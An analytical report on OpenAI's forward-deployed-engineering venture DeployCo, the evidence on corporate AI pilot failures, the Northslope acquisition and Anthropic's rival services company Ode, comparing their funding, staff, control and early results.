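*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared revenue per employee among large listed American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that the heavier adopters did not consistently do better. If poor installation were the main obstacle, as DeployCo assumes, companies that used AI more deeply should have done better. The evidence against that premise is weak, though, because companies with less productive employees may have been keener to try AI, which would hide a real benefit.

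### Where the 95% figure comes from

The best-known evidence for DeployCo's premise is a claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) for Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They reported how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI.

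| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool. Only 20% ran a pilot, so a quarter of those succeeded. Their 75% failure rate is still high, but well below 95%.

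The sample is small too. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents about three of them, and the true rate could be roughly 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues also defined success in more than one way. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it has to be in use beyond the pilot with measurable targets.

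The study measured returns six months after the pilot, but it also found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation. Many large projects therefore could not have shown a return in time. According to its appendix, six months may be too short.

Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes how investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which isn't quite what the research found. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, called it "propagandized clickbait". NANDA does have an interest in the conclusions. It develops infrastructure that lets AI agents work together, and the report recommends agents that learn and remember and includes NANDA's own system among the foundations for them.

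### Whether outside help works

Challapally and colleagues also found that projects with an outside supplier were twice as likely to reach full deployment as those a company built itself. This seems to favor DeployCo, and the finding is plausible because a supplier has usually built something similar before.

But the numbers behind it are confusing. A table gives 66% for partnerships and 33% for internal projects under the heading "% of Deployments", which suggests shares of the successful projects rather than success rates. The two can differ a lot. Suppose companies started 100 internal projects and 50 partnerships, and 10 of the internal projects and 20 of the partnerships succeeded. Partnerships would make up two thirds of the successes, but their success rate would be 40%, four times the 10% rate for internal projects.

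Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the companies that chose partners may have been better at running projects. They also count buying an outside tool as a "partnership", so the result is evidence for buying software at least as much as for having a vendor's engineers work inside the company.

Kim, Kim and Koning ran a better test, a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). They showed one group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, which prompted the founders to look for uses in more parts of the business. These start-ups found 44% more uses than the others, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue.

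Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the experiment took place in a three-month online accelerator, a training programme for young companies. One or two new customers can nearly double a start-up's revenue, for example from $10,000 to $19,000. Showing a bank's managers a few examples won't double the bank's revenue.

The result does support the value of the first part of an engineer's job, finding out where AI would be useful. It also suggests that this part can be cheap, because the start-ups received only information and did the rest themselves. TPG could show its portfolio companies similar examples without hiring anyone from DeployCo. The engineers are more valuable to a company that knows what it wants but can't connect AI to its old computer systems, a problem most start-ups don't have.

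### Weak models or weak software around them

Many companies evidently thought the models themselves were part of the problem. Those that had not invested in AI told Baslandze and colleagues that their reasons included immature technology and uncertain capabilities. In the NANDA research, worries about the quality of model output ranked second among the obstacles to wider use.

Challapally and colleagues concluded otherwise. Their most persuasive evidence comes from a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. The tool produced rigid summaries, so she used ChatGPT for drafting instead and got better results, even though the seller said both used the same underlying technology. If the seller was right, the fault lay in the software around the model, which a good engineer could fix.

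The same lawyer did not trust ChatGPT with important contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. An engineer could help by storing her corrections and adding the relevant ones to each new request, but the model might still misread a clause it had never seen before. DeployCo's engineers can add checks for weaknesses like that, as one did at BBVA, or report the problem to OpenAI and wait for a better model.

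### Data and working routines

KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, is an example of how much the data can matter. In 2025, rather than train a new model, it gave records of its past software migrations to an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors. According to Castellacci, coding errors fell by half and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. The hard part was choosing which of three million documents to give the assistant.

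Economists call this kind of work co-invention, meaning that the buyer has to invent its own use for a technology that someone else made. Castellacci traces the term to Bresnahan and Greenstein's 1996 research on business computing. They found that ready-made tools could do little to reduce the cost, because the work required knowledge of the buyer's own processes. They also found that the cost was higher for more complicated and unusual uses.

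This explanation fits DeployCo best. Its engineers can clean up records and build connections faster than most customers' staff can. But they need people like KPMG's consultants to tell them which documents are out of date, so the customer has to give up some of its best employees' time as well as pay the engineers.

Working routines are harder for an outsider to change. Suppose an insurer takes 20 minutes to write a letter about a claim and then three days to approve it. If AI writes the letter in one minute, the customer still waits three days. To shorten the wait, the insurer would have to send some letters without approval, which an engineer can recommend but can't order. Vikas Taneja of Boston Consulting Group told The Wall Street Journal that consulting partners' strength lay in such organisational changes, Zhao reported. BCG has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells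 this service, but delays like the insurer's are a real problem.

### Staff who won't use the tools

In the NANDA research, the obstacle people reported most often was unwillingness to adopt new tools. Yet employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. Many of these employees used AI but were unwilling to use the tools their employer had bought, and some, like the lawyer, had good reasons.

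Employers cause part of the problem. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), many workers who don't use AI mention restrictions by their employer and a need for training. An engineer can build a tool that people prefer to ChatGPT and teach them to use it, but the employer has to lift the restrictions.

Fear of losing work could also make people resist AI, and more engineers wouldn't help with that. But some evidence suggests this fear isn't the main cause. Yotzov and colleagues found that American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives across the four countries expected a cut of 0.7%. Employees might become less cooperative if they learned of the executives' forecast.

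### Gains that arrive late

AI may take years to pay off, as earlier technologies did. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American factories. They found a J-curve, in which performance falls at first and rises later. Factories that adopted AI had more unfinished goods in stock and bought more robots. Their productivity and profits fell in the short run, most of all at older businesses.

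The pattern could carry over to a bank, although the AI in these factories predates ChatGPT and a bank doesn't have unfinished goods piling up. A bank that runs its old and new systems side by side pays for both while its staff learn, and many of OpenAI's large customers are old companies. Experienced engineers might shorten the bad period, but they would add to the costs while it lasted.

Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs thought AI had improved productivity by more than their companies' revenue and employment figures implied. The same delay may explain the gap, with the improvements yet to reach sales, or the executives may have been too optimistic.

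People can use this explanation to excuse almost any failure by saying the gains will come later. But Yotzov and colleagues did collect a forecast that others can check. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the US expected 2.25%. If most firms still report no effect in early 2029, the delay will be a much less convincing excuse.

### Whether better agents will do the installing

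All of these studies describe AI from 2025 or earlier, and agents have become much better since. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

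An agent that can do freelance programming can also write many of the connections that DeployCo's engineers write. If agents keep improving, a customer might describe what it needs and have an agent read the old databases, then build and test the system. DeployCo would then have spent billions on a skill that every customer could get cheaply from an agent.

OpenAI's own use of AI offers some support for this argument. Until August 2025, its average employee used less than 10% of their tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the programming tool Codex. By the time of OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, every department, including Legal and Recruiting, used Codex as its main AI tool. Use grew as Codex became more capable, which suggests that the limits of earlier versions had held it back. But OpenAI's lawyers work at the same company as some of the world's best AI engineers,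 so an ordinary law firm might not have changed so quickly.

The index also leaves out much of the work of installing AI at a company. A freelance project usually comes with a written brief and the necessary files. At an insurer, for example, someone first has to find out which of three databases holds the current policy, persuade its owner to grant access and decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. Better agents can help find the right database, but people at the company have to decide on access and responsibility.

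OpenAI has already packaged some of the engineers' work as a product. On 22 July 2026 it introduced Presence, a system for running AI agents in jobs such as customer support (OpenAI, 2026). The company using Presence decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. Before launch, the company's staff can test the agent on simulated conversations. After launch, Codex analyses real conversations that went badly and proposes changes, which the staff can test against the current version and approve.

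Presence answers OpenAI's English-language support line, where it resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help. OpenAI reported that the Codex process, with help from the launch team, cut transfers to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. If the 75% is the rate after that improvement, transfers fell from 40% to 25% of issues, or by more than a third. Finding and fixing the failures that lead to transfers is the sort of work that used to take an engineer weeks.

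OpenAI was an easy first customer because it understood the models and its own support records. The outside companies it named were at an earlier stage in July. BBVA was exploring voice support for everyday banking in Mexico, and a company identified only as IAG was exploring support for busy periods, such as during severe weather. SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese.

Customers also can't install Presence by themselves. Kobsik (2026), in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production ready for businesses*, wrote that engineers step in when a job goes beyond what the product can handle. According to OpenAI's announcement, though, its forward deployed engineers and selected systems integrators lead the deployments. OpenAI's help page explains that each deployment has its own review of which data the agent can see, what the system records and how long it keeps the records. Engineers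 don't have to build these controls again, because the product is ready-made, but someone still has to choose the settings for each deployment.

Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's technology chief, by contrast expects better models to increase demand. He told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been wider, according to Wallstreetcn. If models improve faster than companies can change, each new model gives the engineers more to install. Fournier told The Decoder that tasks executives had dismissed as too expensive two years earlier had become routine and now brought a high return.

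He may be right about the gap, but he gave no measurement of it. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power" as a typical user. That figure measures computing use, and some of the difference must come from people who have harder questions. A gap also doesn't necessarily create more work for engineers. Most people use a fraction of what a spreadsheet can do, and few companies hire someone to change that.

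Fournier himself told The Decoder, "Just get a Codex license for $20 and start with it," which is somewhat at odds with DeployCo's business. That is probably good advice for a small company with simple systems, but a large bank needs more help. OpenAI's decision to send engineers out with Presence suggests that it didn't yet trust its agents to do the installation alone.

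## Northslope and the company's first months

Less than two months after its launch, DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, another firm that builds AI systems inside large organisations. OpenAI gave Axios the news exclusively on 8 July 2026. It didn't disclose the price, and the sale still needed regulators' approval.

Former Palantir employees started Northslope in 2024, and it has offices in Denver, New York and London. Its founder and chief executive, Bill Ward, used to be a forward deployed engineer at Palantir. The firm sells applications that run on Palantir's software. Its customers are in fields such as health care, energy, manufacturing and national security. In January 2026 Northslope said its products helped doctors catch cancer earlier and aerospace companies build better rockets, but it named no customers and gave no measurements.

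In December 2025, Northslope announced that Palantir had made it the first member of a partner tier called Vanguard: Elite. A month later, Northslope was still the only member. The title shows that Palantir trusted the firm, but it does not show how the firm compared with other partners.

Most of Northslope's known funding also came from people with Palantir connections. It raised $22 million in January in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round. Palantir's former finance chief founded one of the two lead investors, and Adam Ross, who had been Palantir's first independent director, founded the other. Ross predicted that "the next Palantir will be built on Palantir". Six months later, Northslope agreed to join the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls.

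### Revenue and price

Northslope reported that its revenue grew almost sevenfold in 2025. The firm was new and may have had sales for only part of 2024, which would inflate that figure. For example, if it earned $1 million in the last six months of 2024, it would have earned $2 million in 2025 at the same monthly rate. Sevenfold growth would mean $7 million, or 3.5 times that rate. That is still fast growth, but the firm could be very small.

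The January funding gives a rough idea of the price. Investors in a Series A often get 15% to 25% of the company, and a stake of that size would have valued Northslope at about $90 million to $150 million. Even at twice the higher figure, the purchase would have used less than 8% of DeployCo's $4 billion. DeployCo may also have paid partly in shares.

### How many engineers DeployCo has

Axios reported that the deal would bring DeployCo's total to "hundreds" of forward deployed engineers. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to put its engineers inside your business* that hundreds would come from Northslope alone. This is probably a misreading of Axios, which the article credits for the news, since it gives no other source for the number.

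Northslope was probably much smaller than that. Endeavor Colorado's *Northslope Technologies*, a directory entry, lists 10 to 30 employees. The entry may be out of date, but it includes the January funding. The firm would also have struggled to pay hundreds of people. At $200,000 each, 200 engineers would cost $40 million a year, nearly twice what the firm had raised.

Adding 30 people to Tomoro's 150 would give DeployCo 180, slightly too few for "hundreds". But DeployCo had been hiring since before its launch, and OpenAI was lending it staff, so the total could easily have passed 200. If so, Northslope contributed only a small part of it. DeployCo has not published an exact headcount.

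It is also unclear whether the Northslope sale has closed, and neither company has publicly confirmed it. Zhao, summarising The Wall Street Journal's report of 31 July, wrote that OpenAI had acquired the firm. But journalists often use "acquired" when the companies have only signed an agreement, and three weeks would be quick for a deal that needed regulators' approval.

Northslope's 30 people can't do much to relieve the shortage of engineers. Its experience may be more valuable to DeployCo, since its founders learned the job at Palantir, which invented it. Northslope also describes itself as a software company, and DeployCo could sell its applications to multiple customers, but only to those that also use Palantir.

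Northslope's sales pitch is awkward for DeployCo's investors. Northslope raised money to replace "one-size-fits-all" business software, and private equity firms such as TPG own many companies that sell such software. A Northslope customer might cancel a standard product sold by one of TPG's companies.

### Clients whose systems run on Palantir

Northslope's applications use Palantir's two main products, Foundry and Gotham, and AIP, which connects language models to the data in them. A central part of Palantir's software, which it calls the ontology, represents database records as things employees recognise, such as a part, a supplier or an order, and includes rules about who may see or change them. In December, Ward called "ontology-first AI" the only option for companies that want to lead their industries.

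A hypothetical rocket maker might use a Northslope application that warns of late parts. The application finds a delayed valve in the ontology, identifies which rockets need it and drafts an order to another supplier. The rocket maker has a contract with Palantir for the platform and one with Northslope for the application. The sale of Northslope does not change the Palantir contract or stop the application from working.

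The client's main concern is what happens to the application later. DeployCo could keep improving it on Palantir's platform. This would suit OpenAI reasonably well. AIP can use models from several developers, including OpenAI, so OpenAI could earn money from the application without replacing Palantir. But DeployCo's engineers might be less willing than Northslope's to recommend another developer's model.

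DeployCo could also offer to rebuild the application without Palantir. If the client paid Palantir $3 million a year, and a replacement cost $5 million to build and $1 million a year to run, the client would recover the building cost after two and a half years. But the engineers would have to recreate the ontology and its permissions, and mistakes in either could stop production or expose confidential designs. If other departments also used Palantir, the client would have to keep paying for it and might save very little.

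Palantir now has a partner that belongs to a competitor. It could end Northslope's Elite status, recommend other firms to new customers or stop showing Northslope its unreleased products. But it has a reason to cooperate, because its own customers depend on Northslope's applications and need them properly maintained. Neither Palantir nor OpenAI has said publicly what will happen to the partnership.

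Government clients may also be concerned about DeployCo's Japanese, Spanish and Canadian investors, because American contractors that do classified work have to report foreign ownership. OpenAI's control of DeployCo should make this easier to resolve. Northslope hasn't said whether any of its national security work is classified.

### Who runs DeployCo

OpenAI has not publicly named a chief executive for DeployCo. The most senior person known to work there is Arnaud Fournier, the chief technology officer. Zhao wrote that Fournier had led OpenAI's team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers for four years, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that he co-founded the team in about 2024. Zhao may have been counting all of Fournier's time at OpenAI.

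Some members of that team have moved to DeployCo temporarily. This gives DeployCo people who already know OpenAI's models and researchers, but it leaves fewer for OpenAI's own customers until those engineers return or OpenAI hires replacements. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many it has lent, or for how long.

Brad Lightcap was the executive most closely connected with the venture before its launch. On 3 April he moved from chief operating officer to leading special projects, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). He reported directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of his main tasks was overseeing the joint venture with private equity firms. OpenAI has not announced who took over that task when he left.

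### The executives who left

Three executives who had managed the venture or spoken publicly about it left OpenAI, or announced that they would, within about six weeks.

| Executive | Connection with DeployCo | Departure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo, head of applications | Confirmed in March that OpenAI was building a deployment arm | Early July 2026 | To focus on her health |
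| Brad Lightcap, head of special projects | Oversaw the venture from April | Announced 11 August 2026 | To "start something new" |
| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Spoke for DeployCo at its launch | Announced 13 August 2026 | "To pursue other opportunities" |

Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018 and planned to stay for a few more weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that Lightcap had not said what he would do next, only that it involved "a few important new things the world will need to get right". Lightcap also said he believed in OpenAI "more than ever".

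Dresser had held her job for less than a year. OpenAI thanked her for building the sales team and said she would work with it during a transition period.

None of the three stated reasons concerns DeployCo, and nobody has reported that the venture caused any of the departures. Other senior people left OpenAI in 2026, including Barret Zoph, its head of enterprise sales, in June. OpenAI told Fortune that its turnover was similar to that of other fast-growing companies.

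### Dali Rajic's arrival

OpenAI named Dali Rajic as Dresser's replacement in the same announcement. He had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google bought in 2026, and had earlier run sales at two other software companies. He started in the week of 24 August, as Forlini reported in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken over the revenue organisation when Simo left, and he decided to hire Rajic.

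Rajic took over a commercial organisation of about 1,200 people that had already been through many changes. Current and former employees told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*, that keeping up with the changes was exhausting. Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, was leaving after five months to return to Salesforce, where she had worked with Dresser. Rajic's first major hire was Brian McCarthy, who came from SpaceX in September to run worldwide sales, according to the same article.

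Former colleagues say Rajic treats sales as a science. He counts the first meetings and product demonstrations that new salespeople arrange, and uses those numbers to predict within a few months who will succeed. This method could bring DeployCo more customers, but it would be a poor way to judge the engineers' work, because a system for a bank may take a year to reach daily use. If OpenAI rewarded its salespeople for signing projects quickly, they might also promise more than the available engineers could build.

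OpenAI put Rajic in charge of its global revenue organisation, but it hasn't said whether DeployCo reports to him. DeployCo has its own investors and money, so it could have a separate sales team. A customer that buys from both companies would still want one person responsible for the whole project.

### The first customers and results

DeployCo gave priority to long-standing OpenAI clients when choosing its first customers. These clients have probably already approved OpenAI's security arrangements and trained some of their staff, so the engineers can start sooner. This makes sense for a company with few engineers, but it makes early successes weaker evidence of how newer customers will do. A bank that has used OpenAI's models for two years is more likely to succeed than a manufacturer that has just bought its first licences.

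The preference also conflicts slightly with the plan to reach customers through private equity. Some portfolio companies could qualify as long-standing OpenAI clients, but the others might have to wait.

TPG's Conservice is the only publicly named company where DeployCo itself is known to have started work. TPG announced the project on 4 August, four days after The Wall Street Journal reported that DeployCo was still selecting customers. Both accounts can be true if Conservice was among the first customers DeployCo selected. DeployCo may have other customers that prefer not to be named, and it should also have Tomoro's existing clients.

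By early December 2026, DeployCo had not published its revenue, its number of customers or measured results from any project. It had also not announced any purchases after Northslope.

A rough calculation shows how much DeployCo would have to grow to justify its valuation. If it had 200 engineers and each brought in $500,000 a year, its revenue would be $100 million, and the reported $14 billion valuation would be 140 times that. With 4,000 engineers, the most that The Next Web's unnamed analysts expected within three years, revenue at the same rate would be $2 billion, and the valuation would be seven times revenue. This leaves out income from products, which could make DeployCo much more valuable without so many engineers.

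It is too early to treat the lack of project results as a sign of failure. At the six-to-twelve-month pace Fournier described, a project that began around the start of August 2026 would reach daily use between February and August 2027, and the customer would need more time to measure the gains.

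## Ode, Anthropic's rival services company

Anthropic announced its own services company on 4 May 2026, a week before DeployCo launched. Its founding partners were Goldman Sachs and two private equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists five other backers: Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Singapore's state fund GIC and the venture capital firm Sequoia. The company had no public name until 15 July, when Hellman & Friedman (2026) and the other founders introduced it as "Ode with Anthropic", or Ode for short.

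Ode's backers promised it a total of $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman committed around $300 million each, according to Parekh's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, which leaves about $600 million for Goldman Sachs and the five others. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) attributes the whole $1.5 billion to the four founding partners, but that is unlikely because Goldman would then have put in about twice as much as any of the other three.

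If everyone bought shares at the same price, Anthropic's $300 million would give it 20% of Ode. Anthropic hasn't published its stake. It may have received extra shares for its name or its engineers' help, but it would need a lot of them to hold a majority. The founders' joint press release, published by Goldman Sachs (2026), describes Ode as "a standalone entity" with Anthropic staff working inside its team.

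Anthropic meant Ode for mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that could benefit from AI but lack the engineers to build AI systems themselves. Anthropic left the world's largest companies to consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which already install Claude for them.

Anthropic describes a typical project much as OpenAI does, with Anthropic's own engineers helping the Ode team. Its example is a group of medical practices where doctors spend hours every day on notes, billing codes and insurers' approval forms. The engineers would start by talking with the doctors, who know where their time goes, and build tools that fit the software the doctors already use.

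### Buying engineers who had worked with OpenAI

Like DeployCo, Ode got its first engineers by buying a consultancy. On 21 May it bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May founded in 2024, according to the firm's lawyers, Lowenstein Sandler. Neither side disclosed the price. Taylor became Ode's chief executive and Siegel its chief technology officer, the jobs they had held at Fractional.

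Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal as saying that the acquisition would end that partnership. OpenAI therefore lost, ten days after launching DeployCo, a team that knew its models. The engineers' experience is still useful at Ode, because cleaning up data, setting permissions and testing answers are much the same with any developer's model.

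They may not have to give up OpenAI's models completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* describes Ode as "Claude-first", meaning it uses Claude where it fits and rival models elsewhere.

The second consultancy was Casper Studios, which Ode bought in August, according to CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Before that deal, Ode had roughly 100 engineers, more than half of them former start-up founders, and a Blackstone executive compared them to special forces rather than an army. Soon afterwards, The Wall Street Journal reported about 160 engineers. Casper's staff may account for the difference, or the two reports may have counted differently.

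### How Ode and DeployCo compare

| | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Money promised | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Reported valuation | About $14 billion, including the new money | $1.5 billion, equal to the money promised |
| Control | OpenAI, with a majority stake | No known majority owner; Anthropic supplied about a fifth of the money |
| Investors' protection | Reported minimum return of 17.5%, with a cap on profits | None reported |
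| Staff | "Hundreds" of engineers, including Northslope's | About 160 engineers in August 2026 |
| Target customers | Organisations of many kinds, starting with long-standing OpenAI clients | Mid-sized companies |
| First acquisition | Tomoro, with about 150 people | Fractional AI |

DeployCo has almost three times as much money as Ode, but the difference in staff is probably smaller. Both companies could pay for far more engineers than they have. If Ode paid 160 engineers $485,000 each, the median pay for senior engineers at the leading AI developers, it would spend about $78 million a year, or 5% of its $1.5 billion.

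### What a minority stake means for Anthropic

Anthropic holds 20% of Ode's shares, so it would need other owners' support to win a vote. Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman together appear to hold twice as much. Anthropic can still influence Ode because it lends the company engineers and its name, and could withdraw either if its contract allows.

Ode and Anthropic have different policies on who owns the software they build for customers. Most customers own what Ode builds for them and can keep using it or resell it without paying royalties, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Information. Anthropic's own engineers try to keep ownership of the software they write and license it to the customer. Some companies have refused those terms.

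Blackstone has good reason to prefer Ode's policy. It will eventually sell many of the companies that hire Ode, and a buyer will probably pay more for a company that owns its software than for one that rents it. But the policy could make it harder for Ode to grow without hiring. If a customer owns all the rights to a program, Ode may have to write a new one for the next customer with the same problem.

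OpenAI hasn't said who owns the software that DeployCo builds. OpenAI controls DeployCo, so it could insist on keeping at least some of the rights, as the early plans for co-owned products suggest. This could make DeployCo more profitable, but a customer that cares about ownership might choose Ode.

The difference in control also affects the parents' accounts. A company that owns about 20% of another normally reports only its share of the profit or loss. If Ode lost $100 million in a year, Anthropic would report about $20 million of that. OpenAI controls DeployCo, so it would have to report all of a similar loss there.

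In return, Anthropic gets a smaller share of any success. If Ode became worth $10 billion, a 20% stake would be worth $2 billion. If the OpenAI Deployment Company became worth the same amount, OpenAI's estimated 71% stake would be worth at least $7 billion, provided OpenAI owed the investors nothing extra under the guarantee. Anthropic and OpenAI would also earn money from customers' use of their models, and for Anthropic that could easily matter more than its stake.

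### What the lack of a guarantee changes

If Ode fails, Anthropic could lose its $300 million and the time of the engineers it lent. There are no reports that Anthropic would owe the other investors anything, whereas OpenAI has reportedly promised to protect DeployCo's investors.

Blackstone is taking much more risk with Ode than it would have on DeployCo's reported terms. At DeployCo's reported 17.5% a year, compounded, $300 million would grow to about $672 million in five years. Ode's value would have to rise from $1.5 billion to about $3.4 billion for Blackstone's stake to be worth that much. But Blackstone paid no premium for expected growth, and no reported cap limits its profit.

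Ode's investors therefore have a stronger financial reason to bring it customers, because every profitable project can raise the value of their shares. They seem to be doing so, since about half of Ode's customers are portfolio companies of its investors, including at least six of Blackstone's. TPG's Conservice, by contrast, is the only DeployCo project anyone has named. But this is weak evidence that the guarantee has an effect, because DeployCo says little about its customers.

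### Whether DeployCo was a response to Anthropic

DeployCo launched a week after Anthropic's announcement, which makes it look like a hurried reply. The earlier reports rule that out.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's venture | Anthropic's venture |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Reuters and Bloomberg report talks with private equity firms | |
| 23 March | Reuters reports the 17.5% offer | The same article reports that Anthropic is courting private equity firms too |
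| 22 April | The Financial Times reports that DeployCo is hiring | |
| 4 May | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has secured more than $4 billion | Official announcement |
| 11 May | Official launch | |

The Wall Street Journal reported the $1.5 billion deal just before Anthropic announced it, according to Yuvraj Malik's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs* (2026). OpenAI's talks had already been public for seven weeks. OpenAI could not have negotiated with 19 investors and agreed to buy Tomoro in the week that followed.

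One company may still have copied the other before either plan became public. Both were talking to the same kind of firms, and a private equity manager who had heard one company's proposal could easily have mentioned it to the other. The order of the press reports doesn't show who had the idea first, because it depends on when people chose to talk to journalists.

The two ventures' terms differ so much on control, valuation and the guarantee that neither is likely to have closely copied the other. Both have private equity backing and use embedded engineers, a practice each could have taken from Palantir.

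The evidence that they competed for the same investors is much stronger. At least two firms turned down both companies, so the two were clearly approaching some of the same investors. The reported ban on backing both ventures would have forced others to choose. The State of Brand claimed "zero investor overlap" between them, which fits all the known investors except Goldman Sachs.

This competition also helps explain the timing, because once one side started signing up investors, the other risked losing them if it waited. Both deals were in the news on 4 May, which fits this explanation but could be a coincidence.

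Both companies were also responding to customers who wanted help. Tomoro had worked with OpenAI since 2023, and Fractional since about June 2025. Anthropic had worked with the portfolio companies of Hg, a London private equity firm, since 2024. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said when the company announced Ode that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model".

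Customer demand explains why OpenAI and Anthropic wanted more engineers, but they could have hired engineers without setting up separate companies. Competition for private equity money better explains why they made such similar deals in the same spring. Neither explanation depends on one company having copied the other.

### Which company has more business customers

OpenAI reported more than two million business customers in August 2026, while InterCapital, an investment firm, put Anthropic's total at more than 300,000 around mid-year.

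More than 1,000 of Anthropic's customers each spend over $1 million a year on Claude, for a total of at least $1 billion. InterCapital also reports that eight of the ten largest American companies use Claude. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable count of its million-dollar customers, so it may have as many or more.

These figures don't show either company's market share, because a bank that uses both ChatGPT and Claude counts as a customer of each, and the two companies may define a business customer differently. It is also unclear whether the 300,000 include companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon.

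In late 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI and Google in business use "by some metrics", and ITPro still put Anthropic ahead in spring 2026. OpenAI's business sales then grew quickly. By August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling investors that they were bigger than its consumer sales, though that doesn't show how OpenAI compared with Anthropic. Based on the 2026 figures, OpenAI probably reaches many more organisations, while Anthropic is particularly strong among heavy users.

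Many of those heavy users are programmers, since software engineering is the largest use of Claude among Anthropic's customers. Ode could help Anthropic win other kinds of work. Its engineers are studying how auditors work at the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly so that AI agents can take on some of their tasks.

Anthropic could lose some of these customers because of its rules on data. Parekh notes that in August Anthropic required businesses using its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that it needed the data to catch attacks spread over many requests, but conceded that the rule was commercially risky. OpenAI was previewing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. A hospital or bank with strict privacy rules might therefore prefer OpenAI, which could make Ode's freedom to use other developers' models valuable.

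### Ode's fees and first results

By November, Ode was working with several dozen companies, about half of them in software and business services. Most customers pay a fixed price for Ode to build and launch a system. Ode would like to be paid based on results, but fewer than 10% of its customers pay performance bonuses.

Such bonuses are hard to negotiate because both sides have to agree on what would have happened without AI. Suppose a division's annual profit rises from $20 million to $23 million after Ode installs a system. Ode might claim credit for the whole $3 million, while the customer might attribute $2 million to higher prices. To reduce such arguments, Ode collects data in an exploratory phase and negotiates the bonus afterwards. By then the customer has signed a contract, so Ode has less power to insist on a bonus.

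Some of Ode's managers first suggested investing in customers alongside their owners. Blackstone's team rejected this in favor of bonuses, usually tied to profit targets for one division. All of Ode's Blackstone-owned customers, including Citrin Cooperman, still pay fixed fees.

Hyde, a smaller competitor, has gone further in tying its revenue to results. Nearly half of its contract revenue depends on outcomes such as car sales, perhaps because these are easier to count than improvements in audits. Hyde sends two engineers for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Bain Capital, a lead partner in DeployCo, also backs Hyde through its venture capital arm, Bain Capital Ventures.

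The most detailed result for Ode comes from LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance. LogicGate paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers. Setup used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or less. LogicGate owns the agent and has begun selling it to other companies. It plans a public launch for the end of November.

If LogicGate starts charging customers only when the software is ready, a customer who pays $100,000 a year would bring in about $8,200 more by starting 30 days earlier. LogicGate would need about 365 such customers to recover a $3 million fee from this alone. LogicGate would also save some employee time, but selling the agent may be worth more than using it.

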